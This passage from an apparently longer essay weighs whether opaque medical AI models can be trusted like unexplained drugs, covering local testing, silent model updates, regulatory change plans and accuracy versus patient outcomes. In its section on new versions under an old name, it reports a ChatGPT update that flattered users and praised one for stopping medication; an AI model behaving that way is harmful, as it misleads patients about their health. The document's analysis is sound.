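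These failures resemble the ones that affect models. When clopidogrel is used in a country where more people have a faulty gene, its effect on each type of patient stays the same but the mix of patients changes, as in an input shift. When bacteria become resistant, the same drug no longer cures the same infection, as in a relation shift. Grote is wrong if he means that drug effects reliably hold for new patients.

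Biologists could often predict which patients a drug would fail because they could identify the relevant gene or enzyme and measure it. But nobody can list in advance all the features that affect an opaque model's output. A radiologist would not have guessed, for example, that the style of a letter in the corner of an X-ray could change a model's diagnosis.

Even so, doctors did not always need to know the mechanism. To find out whether an antibiotic will work, a laboratory grows the patient's bacteria with the drug and checks whether they die. This test works just as well if nobody knows how the bacteria resist. Hospitals pool the results into local tables of which drugs still work, and doctors use these to choose a treatment before the patient's own result is ready.

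### Disclosure or explanation

Blackman and Veerapen think Grote has found a real problem, but they don't think explaining a model's outputs will solve it. In their view, a model that fails in new hospitals has a defect in its algorithm or its training data, and outsiders can find the defect if the developers are open about how they built the model. Grote says transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. He prefers networks with some understandable parts built in, partly because developers can check those parts for shortcuts.

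The COVID-19 study supports Blackman and Veerapen up to a point. All the X-rays of patients with the disease came from one group of sources, and all those of patients without it came from another. Anyone who read this would have had reason to distrust the result, even without a heat map.

But DeGrave and his colleagues also trained models on the Valencia images. They expected fewer shortcuts there because both groups of patients came from the same region and the same research team had published both collections. These models also did well on X-rays from their own sources and badly on the others. A description of the data would have looked reassuring, and checking a patient's age and sex against it would not have revealed the fault. Heat maps and altered images showed that the models relied on shortcuts.

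These explanations were tools for the people checking the model. A doctor does not need one for every patient if someone competent has already looked for shortcuts and published what they found. Theunissen and Browning ask for a similar "institutional explanation", in which developers would tell doctors how and on whom they trained the model, where it should not be used, and who will check it over time. For example, a doctor who knows that a skin cancer model was trained mostly on light skin can be careful with it when a patient has dark skin.

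Developers also have to be willing to disclose. Epic kept its formula private, and the companies behind the leading language models do not publish full lists of their training data. Even a full list might not help much, because no doctor could compare a patient with a large part of the internet.

### Testing the model locally

A hospital can find out how well a model works on its own patients even if it cannot learn what the model relies on. It can run the model on last year's scans and compare the outputs with what happened to the patients, without putting anyone at risk. Drugs are harder to check because a hospital cannot test them on past patients in this way. If doctors in Shanghai doubted that the results of a Boston trial of clopidogrel held for their patients, they would have to run another trial, which would take years.

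To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs to test the model on roughly 140 patients with the disease. That takes 700 records if 20% of its patients have the disease and 7,000 if 2% do, and each record needs a reliable diagnosis to compare with the model's. MetroHealth had 1,850 visits with sepsis in about a year and could do this easily. A village clinic in Thailand could not, and would have to rely on results from similar clinics nearby.

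Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them on their own patients. Paige Nong and her colleagues reported in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals used such models, and that 61% of those had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients.

A local test also measures only average performance for the patients and conditions of the time. Staff at Michigan could not have learned from one that a new virus would change what a fever indicated, and a local test can miss a shortcut that happens to work locally. The hospital therefore has to repeat the test, and drugs and devices need surveillance after they go on sale partly for the same reason. Staff who know what a model relies on could anticipate some failures without waiting for the next test. If they know that it gives weight to fever, they can expect more errors as soon as a new cause of fever appears.

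The difference between drugs and models is therefore one of degree, but it is large. A drug is the same chemical in every hospital, and its effect varies mostly with the patient's body or the infection, which usually change slowly. A model's accuracy depends on these too, but also on cameras, record-keeping, staff habits and the way people write, any of which can change in an afternoon. Testing a model can make up for much of this, because it is quicker and cheaper than a drug trial.

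Under the narrower version of premise 2, the evidence must come from patients like those who will receive the treatment. For a drug, this mostly means patients with similar biology and illness, but for a diagnostic model they must also have been photographed, recorded and cared for in a similar way. With this added requirement, premise 3 can still hold despite Grote's objection, but a hospital can seldom rely on a published trial alone. It needs recent results from its own patients or very similar ones, obtained with the same version of the model that its doctors are using.

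## Silent updates: whether the model in use is the one that was tested

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients learns how accurate that version is. If the developer then changes the model without telling anyone, the hospital's doctors will keep quoting an accuracy figure for software they no longer use. Drug trials rarely go out of date like this. The lithium psychiatrists prescribe today is the same substance Danish patients took in the 1970 discontinuation trial.

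Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, uses this difference to object to the precedent argument. He says a drug's mechanism is constant even when nobody knows what it is, and that the drug may affect two patients differently only because their bodies differ. Some models, however, keep changing after a regulator has approved them. If Stier is right, the evidence for a model may be as strong as the evidence for a drug when the trial ends but become weaker afterwards, which would undermine premise 3.

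Stier also argues that a system's success in a population of patients doesn't prove that it will help a particular patient. The same is true of lithium, since a trial measures an average. He thinks this gap is especially dangerous when nobody understands the algorithm and it keeps changing. Lithium is also poorly understood, but it doesn't change. Stier offers this as a warning and doesn't claim empirical support for it, so how much it matters depends on how often medical models change and whether doctors find out.

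### Locked, adaptive and hosted models

A locked model's weights don't change after it is tested and released, so the same input always goes through the same calculation. An adaptive model continues to learn from new data. For example, a sepsis model might adjust its weights every night using that day's patient records.

Adaptive models can keep up with changes in patients and equipment, but they can also learn a misleading pattern, as the pneumonia network did when it rated patients with asthma as low risk. If doctors give antibiotics early because of the sepsis model's warnings, many of the flagged patients may never develop sepsis. A model that learns from their records may then stop flagging the patients who most need treatment.

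Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, describe an "update problem" that regulators face after finding a model safe and effective. If they authorise only the version they examined, patients lose much of the benefit of a system that can improve, but if they let the model go on learning, doctors may soon be using something no regulator has examined. Babic and colleagues note that this problem doesn't usually arise for drugs or ordinary medical devices.

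Stier expects future decision-support systems to be adaptive, but developers have so far been cautious. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 2% of the AI devices authorised in the United States had a reported update involving retraining on new data.

Most large language models run on the computers of the company that made them, and hospitals send questions to them over the internet. Each version may be locked, but the company can replace it with another under the same name. The hospital has no copy, so it cannot keep the old version or compare the weights of the two.

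### New versions under an old name

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI changed the default model in ChatGPT but kept the name GPT-5. Later that month the company reported that, in its own automated tests, the new version handled difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm as it should 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the old one. If these figures are right, the update was a clear improvement, but people used a model that answered differently in such conversations for more than three weeks before OpenAI published the comparison.

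An update in April 2025 caused ChatGPT to flatter people and agree with almost anything they told it. One widely shared screenshot showed it praising a user for stopping their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that its tests before release had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Two years earlier, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou had measured the effect of updates by giving questions from the US medical licensing examination to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely moved, even though 28% of its answers changed. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because language models generate text partly at random. Even so, someone who looked only at GPT-3.5's score would have missed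 how many of its answers had changed.

Hospitals can avoid some of these surprises by using a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the company retires it. Companies that sell access to their models usually offer dated versions alongside a general name that switches to the newest version. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. But many hospitals buy software from another firm that builds a hosted model into its product, and they learn of a new version only if that firm tells them.

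Since January 2025, US certification rules have required suppliers of electronic health records to describe to hospitals the predictive models they provide, including how often they update them. A hospital can learn from this how often to expect changes, but not necessarily what each change did. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping the requirement.

### Two versions with the same accuracy

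An update can change a model's answers for many patients even if the new version is as accurate as the old one. Suppose each version makes 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, so both are 90% accurate. If they are wrong about the same 100 patients, they agree on every case. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree about 200 patients, because whenever one is wrong the other is right. In general, if they share *k* mistakes, they disagree on 200 − 2*k* cases.

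This matters to doctors who have learned where the old version goes wrong. Say that 150 of the 1,000 patients have scars from old lung infections, and the old version makes 90 of its mistakes on them and 10 on everyone else. The radiologists notice the pattern, so they read the scarred patients' X-rays themselves, getting 15 wrong, and accept the model's output for the other 850. Together, they and the model make 25 mistakes.

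The new version is reliable on scarred lungs. But it makes 90 mistakes on the 150 X-rays taken with a portable machine, all of patients without scars, and 10 on the other patients without scars. If nobody tells the radiologists, they will go on checking the scarred lungs and trusting the model elsewhere. They will make the same 15 mistakes and accept all 100 of the model's, 115 in total. If someone tells them about the new weakness, they can check the portable X-rays instead. If they also get 15 of those wrong, and accept the model's other 10 mistakes, the total is 25 again.

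Doctors may be able to learn an opaque model's weak spots only through experience. They cannot inspect a new version's reasoning to find out which of their old habits are still safe.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a computer game to study the effect of updates. Online workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also ask for the true answer, which earned them nothing. A worker who accepted all the advice would break even on average, so the only way to make money was to learn when the program was wrong. Its mistakes followed a rule, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

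After 75 objects, the researchers gave some workers a new program that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. For some of them, the new program was wrong only about objects the old one had also got wrong, such as small blue squares, and their results improved. For others, it made new kinds of mistake. These workers did worse than those who kept the old program, because they had to learn when the new one was wrong.

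Doctors would probably lose less from a new version than the workers did, because doctors would have learned less about the old version's mistakes. The workers found out at once whether each answer was right, and the program's mistakes followed a simple rule. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and a real model's mistakes may have no visible pattern.

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how well an update preserves what users have learned. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the X-ray example, the old version was right for 900 patients and the new version was right for 800 of those 900, so the score is 89%.

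They then trained models on three tasks, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. When they used a simple statistical model to predict deaths in hospital, the extra data raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 40%. This can happen because the AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, and a model can rank them better while putting more of them on the wrong side of the cut-off. In the other five comparisons, the score ranged from 53% to 76%. A model trained on 200 examples is very crude, so updates to commercial models are probably less disruptive.

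Developers can train a new version to avoid mistakes the old one didn't make. Ordinary training minimises a penalty *L* for errors. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty *D*, which counts errors only on cases the old version got right, and minimised *L* + *λD*. A larger *λ* gives more weight to preserving the old version's successes. They found that developers could often preserve more of these successes with little loss of accuracy, though preserving a very high share of them reduced accuracy more.

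### Lemons and limes

Stier is right that a substance doesn't change its mechanism, but people who alter the substance without knowing which part of it works may remove that part without noticing.

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. In 1795 the Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its ships, and scurvy soon became rare in the fleet. Nobody yet knew that the body needs vitamin C or that lemons contain it. Many doctors thought the juice worked because it was acidic.

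In the 1860s the Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies, which British growers could supply. The lime juice contained much less vitamin C, and storage and processing destroyed some of that. But limes are at least as sour as lemons, so anyone who thought the acid prevented scurvy had no reason to worry about the switch.

The failure went unnoticed for years because steamships had shortened voyages enough that sailors got fresh food before their vitamin C ran out. Then scurvy broke out on the Navy's Arctic expedition of 1875–76. An official inquiry blamed the commander for sending sledging parties out without lime juice. But the men had drunk it every day on board during the winter and fell ill within weeks of leaving, too soon if the juice had been protecting them. Some doctors concluded that citrus juice didn't prevent scurvy and blamed tainted meat instead.

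In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London found in animal tests that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice. Biochemists identified vitamin C as the active substance in 1932.

The Navy's switch from lemon to lime juice was a silent update to an unexplained treatment. Sailors kept receiving "lime juice," a name people had long used for lemon juice too, and had no way to tell that it had stopped working. The Navy could have prevented this without knowing how vitamin C works, either by repeating Lind's trial with limes or by keeping a treatment that worked until it had tested the replacement.

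### Reformulated thyroid tablets

Modern drug makers know which molecule is the active ingredient, but they still change the other ingredients. In 2007 GlaxoSmithKline introduced a new version of Eltroxin, the thyroid hormone tablet that about 70,000 New Zealanders were taking. It contained the same dose of the same hormone but different inactive ingredients.

New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug in about 30 years. In the 18 months after the change it received more than 1,400, or roughly 2,000 times as many per year. Tests found that the new tablets contained the right amount of hormone. Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie described the episode in the *BMJ* in 2009 and attributed much of the surge to alarming media coverage and poor communication with patients. Faasse and her colleagues later found that patients became more likely to report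 particular symptoms after television news had mentioned those symptoms.

Some of these patients may still have absorbed the new tablets differently, but their doctors could measure thyroid hormones in their blood and adjust the dose. New Zealanders could see and taste that their tablets had changed, although the active ingredient was the same. Diagnostic models usually pose the opposite problem, because a company can replace the model entirely while the doctor still sees the same screen and product name.

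### How regulators check a changed drug

Manufacturers in the United States must report changes to how they make an approved drug, and the rules depend on how likely a change is to affect patients. A company must get the FDA's approval before a major change, such as a substantial change to the inactive ingredients. It must notify the agency of a moderate change, and can sometimes go ahead after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. It can describe a minor change, such as replacing a machine with an identical one, in its annual report.

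When a company makes a major change to a tablet, it may have to show that the new version is bioequivalent to the old one, meaning that the body absorbs the same amount at about the same speed. A few dozen healthy volunteers usually take both versions on separate occasions, in random order. Researchers measure the drug in their blood over several hours and compare the peak level and the total exposure. For most drugs, they have to show with 90% confidence that the average ratio of new to old is between 80% and 125% on both measures.

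This works even when nobody knows how the drug works. If the same molecule reaches the blood in the same amounts at the same times, it should have the same effects on the brain or the heart. Researchers therefore don't need to repeat the trials that showed the drug helped patients.

Bioequivalence testing has the same weakness as comparing two models' accuracy, since equal averages can hide differences between individuals. In 2017 Merck changed the inactive ingredients in Levothyrox, a thyroid tablet taken by about three million people in France, and tens of thousands of patients reported side effects. The company had compared the two versions in 204 volunteers and found almost the same average exposure. Didier Concordet and his colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found that more than half of the volunteers had absorbed noticeably more or less from the new tablet than from the old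 one. Critics replied that each volunteer had taken each version only once, and that people absorb different amounts of the same tablet on different days. The trial could not show how much of the variation was due to the new formula.

The method is also less reliable for large, complicated molecules. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson changed the stabiliser in the Eprex it sold outside the United States. Eprex is a protein that stimulates red blood cell production. Over the next few years, some kidney patients developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and the natural hormone it copies, and they stopped producing red blood cells. A comparison of blood levels in healthy volunteers would not have predicted this, and researchers still dispute exactly how the new version caused it.

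A model has no equivalent of a drug's blood level. Its developers can measure how much each weight has changed, but the size of the changes doesn't reliably predict how many outputs will differ. To find out, they have to run both versions on real cases and see where the answers differ.

A hospital could easily check whether a hosted model has changed by running the same 300 old X-rays through it every week. If an update changes 1% of the model's answers, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will change. The hospital doesn't need to know the correct diagnoses, because it is only comparing the model's answers with its earlier ones. For a language model, the hospital would first have to find out how often the answers vary without an update.

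### Plans for changing a model

The closest counterpart to the rules on drug manufacturing is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which US law has provided for since December 2022. A manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change to an authorised device. But it can describe planned changes in a PCCP, which the FDA reviews together with the original model, and then make them without another application.

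The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The previous edition, from December 2024, gives more detail on what the FDA expects. The manufacturer should propose a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. It should say how often it will update the model, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. It should also set the standard that a new version must meet before release. The FDA is willing to consider adaptive models under such a plan, but suggests limits on how far they may change by themselves.

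The agency also recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users that the device has a plan, what has changed, how well the current version performs and how they will learn about updates. A manufacturer may propose another approach. But once a plan is authorised, a company that departs from it would generally be selling an illegal device, which the FDA could seize.

The makers of Fibresolve, a model that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, have already used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the retrained version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The makers kept the test patients separate from those used for retraining, and checked that the new version did no worse than the old one in particular patient groups.

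The comparison between groups matters because two versions can meet the same overall targets while making mistakes on different patients. But developers will find only the differences they think to look for. In the X-ray example, they would find the new problem by comparing portable X-rays with others, but might miss it if they compared only age groups.

Few manufacturers use these plans. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*, the FDA cleared 295 AI devices in 2025, of which 30 (10%) had one. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a study of devices from 2023 to 2025 by Patryk Dabek and his colleagues, who also found that most manufacturers had no plan and called this a missed opportunity. Low use isn't necessarily bad for patients, because a company that never intends to change its model doesn't need a plan, and one without a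 plan still has to apply to the FDA before making a significant change.

Babic and colleagues doubted from the start that regulators should rely on advance plans, and wanted them to focus on continuous monitoring. Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody foresaw, such as a new virus changing what a fever indicates, but only after the model has begun to fail. A comparison before release can prevent some of the harm, so it makes sense to do both.

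Neither helps much with a chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative, since the FDA has generally not authorised such products as medical devices. A manufacturer also cannot use a plan to swap in whatever language model is newest. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an authorised plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

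### Locked models with changing data

Stier's objection is a good reason to reject unannounced changes, but not a reason to reject a locked model, however opaque. A hospital that holds the model's file can confirm that every weight matches the version researchers tested. In this respect the model is more constant than a drug, because even tablets from the same batch differ slightly.

Stier anticipates this reply. He compares a locked model to a fixed recipe for pudding and points out that the ingredients may still vary. Future systems may search several databases before recommending a treatment, so their answers could change even if their algorithms don't. He concedes that a developer could lock the data sources too, but says that errors would still be hard to detect because the algorithm is opaque and there is so much data.

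Freezing the algorithm may not be enough to keep a model as it was when tested. If a language model looks up treatment guidelines before it answers, a new guideline can change its advice overnight. But the hospital can treat the guideline database as part of the model's version, record the database's date, and repeat its tests when the database changes. If the sources change too often for that, the hospital is in effect using an adaptive model and should monitor it like one.

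A drug's effect can also vary with the patient's diet. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, works by interfering with vitamin K, so its effect changes if a patient starts eating much more spinach. The drug's mechanism stays the same, but doctors have to test the patient's blood regularly and adjust the dose. They were doing this in the 1950s, about twenty years before biochemists worked out how warfarin blocks the vitamin.

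Faults in the systems that run a hosted model can also change its answers. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three such faults had made some answers from its Claude models worse during August and early September. One fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English text. The company had not replaced the models, so a hospital that had chosen a dated version could still have received faulty answers.

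Babic and colleagues therefore think that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the main risks of medical AI. Even a locked model can become less accurate as patients and equipment change. Locking only lets a hospital know which version its test results describe. Premise 3 requires at least that the evidence come from the version in use, including any data sources it draws on. A hospital lacks such evidence if it uses a hosted model under a general name and cannot tell when the company replaces it, however well an earlier version performed in a trial.

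## Diagnosis and treatment: how each is shown to help patients

A hospital may know which version of a model it is running and how often that version is right about its own patients without knowing whether those patients are better off. Researchers who measure a model's accuracy count correct diagnoses, which can help patients only when somebody acts on them. In the 1970 lithium trial, researchers instead counted relapses, which patients wanted to avoid.

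This is a problem for premise 3, that opaque models can have the same kind of evidence as unexplained drugs. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC describe a model's outputs, but evidence like that for lithium would have to show what happened to the patients.

### From output to outcome

A drug acts on the body whatever the doctor believes, so researchers can test it against a placebo. If neither doctors nor patients know who is taking the drug, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the drug. Nobody can test a diagnosis this way, because a diagnosis works only by changing what doctors and patients believe and do. A diagnostic model's output would have no effect if researchers hid it from everyone.

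Ruth is the imaginary patient whose X-ray a model flagged as probable lung cancer after a radiologist had read it as normal. For the flag to lengthen her life, all of this has to go right:

1. The radiographer takes an image that the model can read.
2. The model is right, and the flag tells the doctor something she didn't already know.
3. The doctor notices the flag, takes it seriously and orders a CT scan.
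4. Ruth agrees to the scan, and it shows the cancer.
5. Treating the cancer now works better than treating it later would have.

An accuracy test measures only whether a model is right, and its result may not hold in a hospital whose images are worse than the test images. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators used ultrasound to scan the same five patients, with help from an AI system. The system's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators. The operators' recommendations about whether to take a biopsy were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the system's output and 69.2% afterwards. With only five patients, the experiment can't show how well the system works in general, but it does show that the system's accuracy depended partly on who used it.

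The second step can fail even when the model is right. For example, a sepsis alert doesn't help if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. At the third step, the doctor may ignore a correct alert because she has seen too many false ones.

Thyroid cancer screening in South Korea, for example, failed at the last step. Around 2000, doctors began offering ultrasound scans of the thyroid to large numbers of healthy people. Hyeong Sik Ahn and his colleagues reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that the rate of diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while the death rate from the disease had barely changed. The extra diagnoses were mostly correct, but most of the tumours were small ones that would never have caused trouble, and a more accurate scan would have found more of them. Surgeons removed all or part of the thyroid from most of these patients, many of whom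 then needed hormone tablets for life.

A drug's benefit also depends on whether patients take it. The World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that only about half of patients with long-term illnesses in rich countries take their medicines as prescribed. But a drug trial usually compares everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo, including those who stopped taking their tablets, so its result already reflects some of the effect of missed doses. A test of a diagnostic model on old X-rays doesn't reflect how people would use the model's output.

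### Ten more detections

Imagine that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The hospital's old model finds 80 of them, and a new one finds 90. If doctors act on half of the ten extra detections, five more people receive treatment. If treatment spares one in five of them a bad outcome, one patient in the original 1,000 benefits. The calculation is a simple product:

extra patients helped = extra detections × share acted on × share helped by treatment

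Raising sensitivity by ten percentage points therefore raises the benefit by a tenth of a percentage point. The hospital could achieve more by keeping the old model and persuading doctors to act on more of its correct flags. If they acted on 60% of the 80 instead of 50%, eight more people would be treated, compared with five more under the new model.

The new model may also find more cases only because it flags more people. Suppose it wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients and the old one flagged 45. If doctors act on half of the 45 extra false alarms too, about 22 more healthy people have a biopsy. If biopsies seriously harm one patient in 100, this would offset little of the benefit, but a rate of one in 22 would cancel it.

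An effect this small is very hard to measure. Suppose that treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome from 40% to 20% among people with the disease. A drug trial would need about 80 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting this, because everyone in the trial is ill and everyone in one group is offered the drug. In a trial of the two models, most participants are healthy, and most of the ill ones would receive the same care with either model. There would be 32 bad outcomes per 1,000 people with the old model and 31 with the new one. Detecting that difference would require about 480,000 people in each group.

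About 6,600 people in each group would be enough if the model were compared with no detection at all, because there would then be 40 bad outcomes per 1,000 without it. But hospitals that already have good doctors or an older model usually want to know the smaller difference between the new model and what they have.

Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to report a test's accuracy and assume that it helps patients. Before the CAST trial, cardiologists similarly assumed that suppressing extra heartbeats would help patients. Finding more disease seems more likely to help than suppressing extra heartbeats did, but the Korean scans found a great deal of disease without any clear effect on deaths.

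### Finding out whether a diagnosis was right

A person who takes a painkiller that doesn't work knows within hours, but a patient whose small lung cancer was missed on an X-ray may feel well for years. By the time she has symptoms, she may be at another hospital, and her doctors there may never look up the old X-ray.

Some screening programmes deal with this by matching their records against a cancer registry to find people who had a clear result and then developed cancer before their next appointment. This gives a fair count of serious misses, but only after a year or more, and a hospital may have a new version of the model by then.

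The diagnosis used to score the model may also be wrong. Joann Elmore and her colleagues reported in 2015 that American pathologists examining breast biopsies agreed with an expert panel's diagnosis 75% of the time. They matched the panel on 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of samples with atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but are not cancer. A developer who used one pathologist's reading as the correct answer would train and test the model on some wrong diagnoses.

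Wrong labels can make a better model look worse. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a model that is right about every patient scores 95%, while one that has learned to repeat the pathologist's mistakes could score 100%. Developers can reduce the problem by asking several specialists to label each case, or by waiting to see what happens to the patient, which is slower and costs more.

An individual patient's outcome doesn't show whether a preventive drug worked, so drugs don't always give faster feedback than diagnoses. None of the survivors in the ISIS-2 trial could tell whether aspirin had saved them. A person on lithium who goes a year without an episode might have gone without one anyway. Doctors accept these drugs without feedback from individual patients, so the lack of such feedback isn't by itself a reason to reject a diagnostic model.

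A diagnosis can be easier to check than the effect of a preventive drug. A biopsy can show whether a patient has cancer, but no test can show whether aspirin prevented a particular heart attack. Doctors trust preventive drugs because researchers compared deaths or relapses in large groups with and without the drugs, which Lawrence Craven, an early advocate of aspirin for preventing heart attacks, never did. Preventive drugs are therefore a precedent only for opaque models that have comparable evidence of patient outcomes.

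### The case for a less accurate model

The gap between accuracy and outcomes is central to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's objection to London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). They accept that unexplained drugs are a powerful argument against banning opaque models altogether. But they think the precedent doesn't rule out preferring models that doctors can understand, even when those models are less accurate.

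Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Carrie Cai and her colleagues in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to draw their attention to suspicious parts of an image. One said that it "doesn't have to be very accurate". Hatherley and colleagues argue that if doctors dislike opaque models enough to avoid them, patients get no benefit from the models' extra accuracy. They add that this gives developers a reason to build interpretable models even if the doctors are merely prejudiced.

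Hatherley and colleagues also think the preference for interpretable models can be justified. Research on algorithm aversion has found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it do well. Hatherley and colleagues report that this is most common when people are experts, when they have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. They also cite Rudin's argument that interpretable models can often match opaque ones, in which case doctors would give up little or nothing by choosing them.

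The worked example shows how the argument could succeed. If an opaque model finds 90 of the 100 ill patients and doctors act on half of its correct flags, 45 people receive treatment. An interpretable model that finds only 85 would match that number if doctors acted on 53% of its correct flags, and exceed it if they acted on more, even though its sensitivity is five percentage points lower.

But the calculation assumes that doctors who understand the model act on more of its correct flags without also acting on more of its false alarms. If they act on more of both, the harm from unnecessary biopsies grows too. The argument therefore works only if understanding the model helps doctors tell right advice from wrong, or at least if the extra benefit exceeds the extra harm.

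The claim about prejudice is weaker. Many doctors rejected Semmelweis's handwashing, and the right response was to persuade them, not to look for a less effective method they preferred. Developers may have to accept doctors' preferences in the short run, but hospitals can train doctors and show them a model's results.

Groups also differ in how much they say they want explanations. In a survey described in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust. Hatherley and colleagues cite two citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put explanation above accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. Neither result shows whether explainable or opaque models lead to better decisions.

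### Right advice and wrong advice

Experiments confirm that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help a doctor. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but often didn't use them, even though GPT-4 can give reasons in plain English.

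More recent results are better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, who tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with AI in either role than with conventional resources, but still not clearly better than the AI alone.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows how far bad advice can mislead doctors, but it doesn't measure how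 often this happens in practice, because few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

Doctors can be misled by wrong AI advice and still do better overall if such advice is rare. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. The feedback would therefore improve their average accuracy if the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time. Students lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, so it would have to be right more than about 42% of the time for them to benefit.

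These studies measure the effect of advice, but the objection to London depends on what explanations add. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow advice, but there was no sign that they made people better at judging it.

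To test how explanations affect clinicians' use of deliberately biased models, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Biased advice reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop as part of an argument that transparency can be counterproductive. But the explanations did not reduce accuracy further, and the small improvement could have been due to chance.

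Other results are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The radiologists in Senoner's study were likewise better at judging a model's advice when they had heat maps. So explanations can help doctors judge advice, but not reliably.

An explanation is most dangerous when it makes a wrong answer look well supported. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to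 wrong ones.

When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they thought none did. That is a sensible way to use evidence. But when physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the model's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

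These last numbers are small, and the comparison wasn't randomised. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a source supported it. Chanda and colleagues also didn't test the same answers without sources, so the experiment can't show whether the sources did more good than harm. But it suggests that doctors who check a model's reasons can still be misled if the reasons look good.

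Some doctors can also improve on bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied advice about treatment, not diagnosis, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. On past records, their system seemed to do better than doctors overall, but not in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex cases and asked them to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A panel of five experts had already rated every option.

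Physicians without advice chose one of the best treatments 47% of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have given them only 32%. When the advice was poor, they often chose a slightly different treatment that was better. The nine-point improvement over unaided physicians could have been due to chance, but the physicians who saw the advice clearly did better than they would have by always following it. A few said it had made them think harder about the patient.

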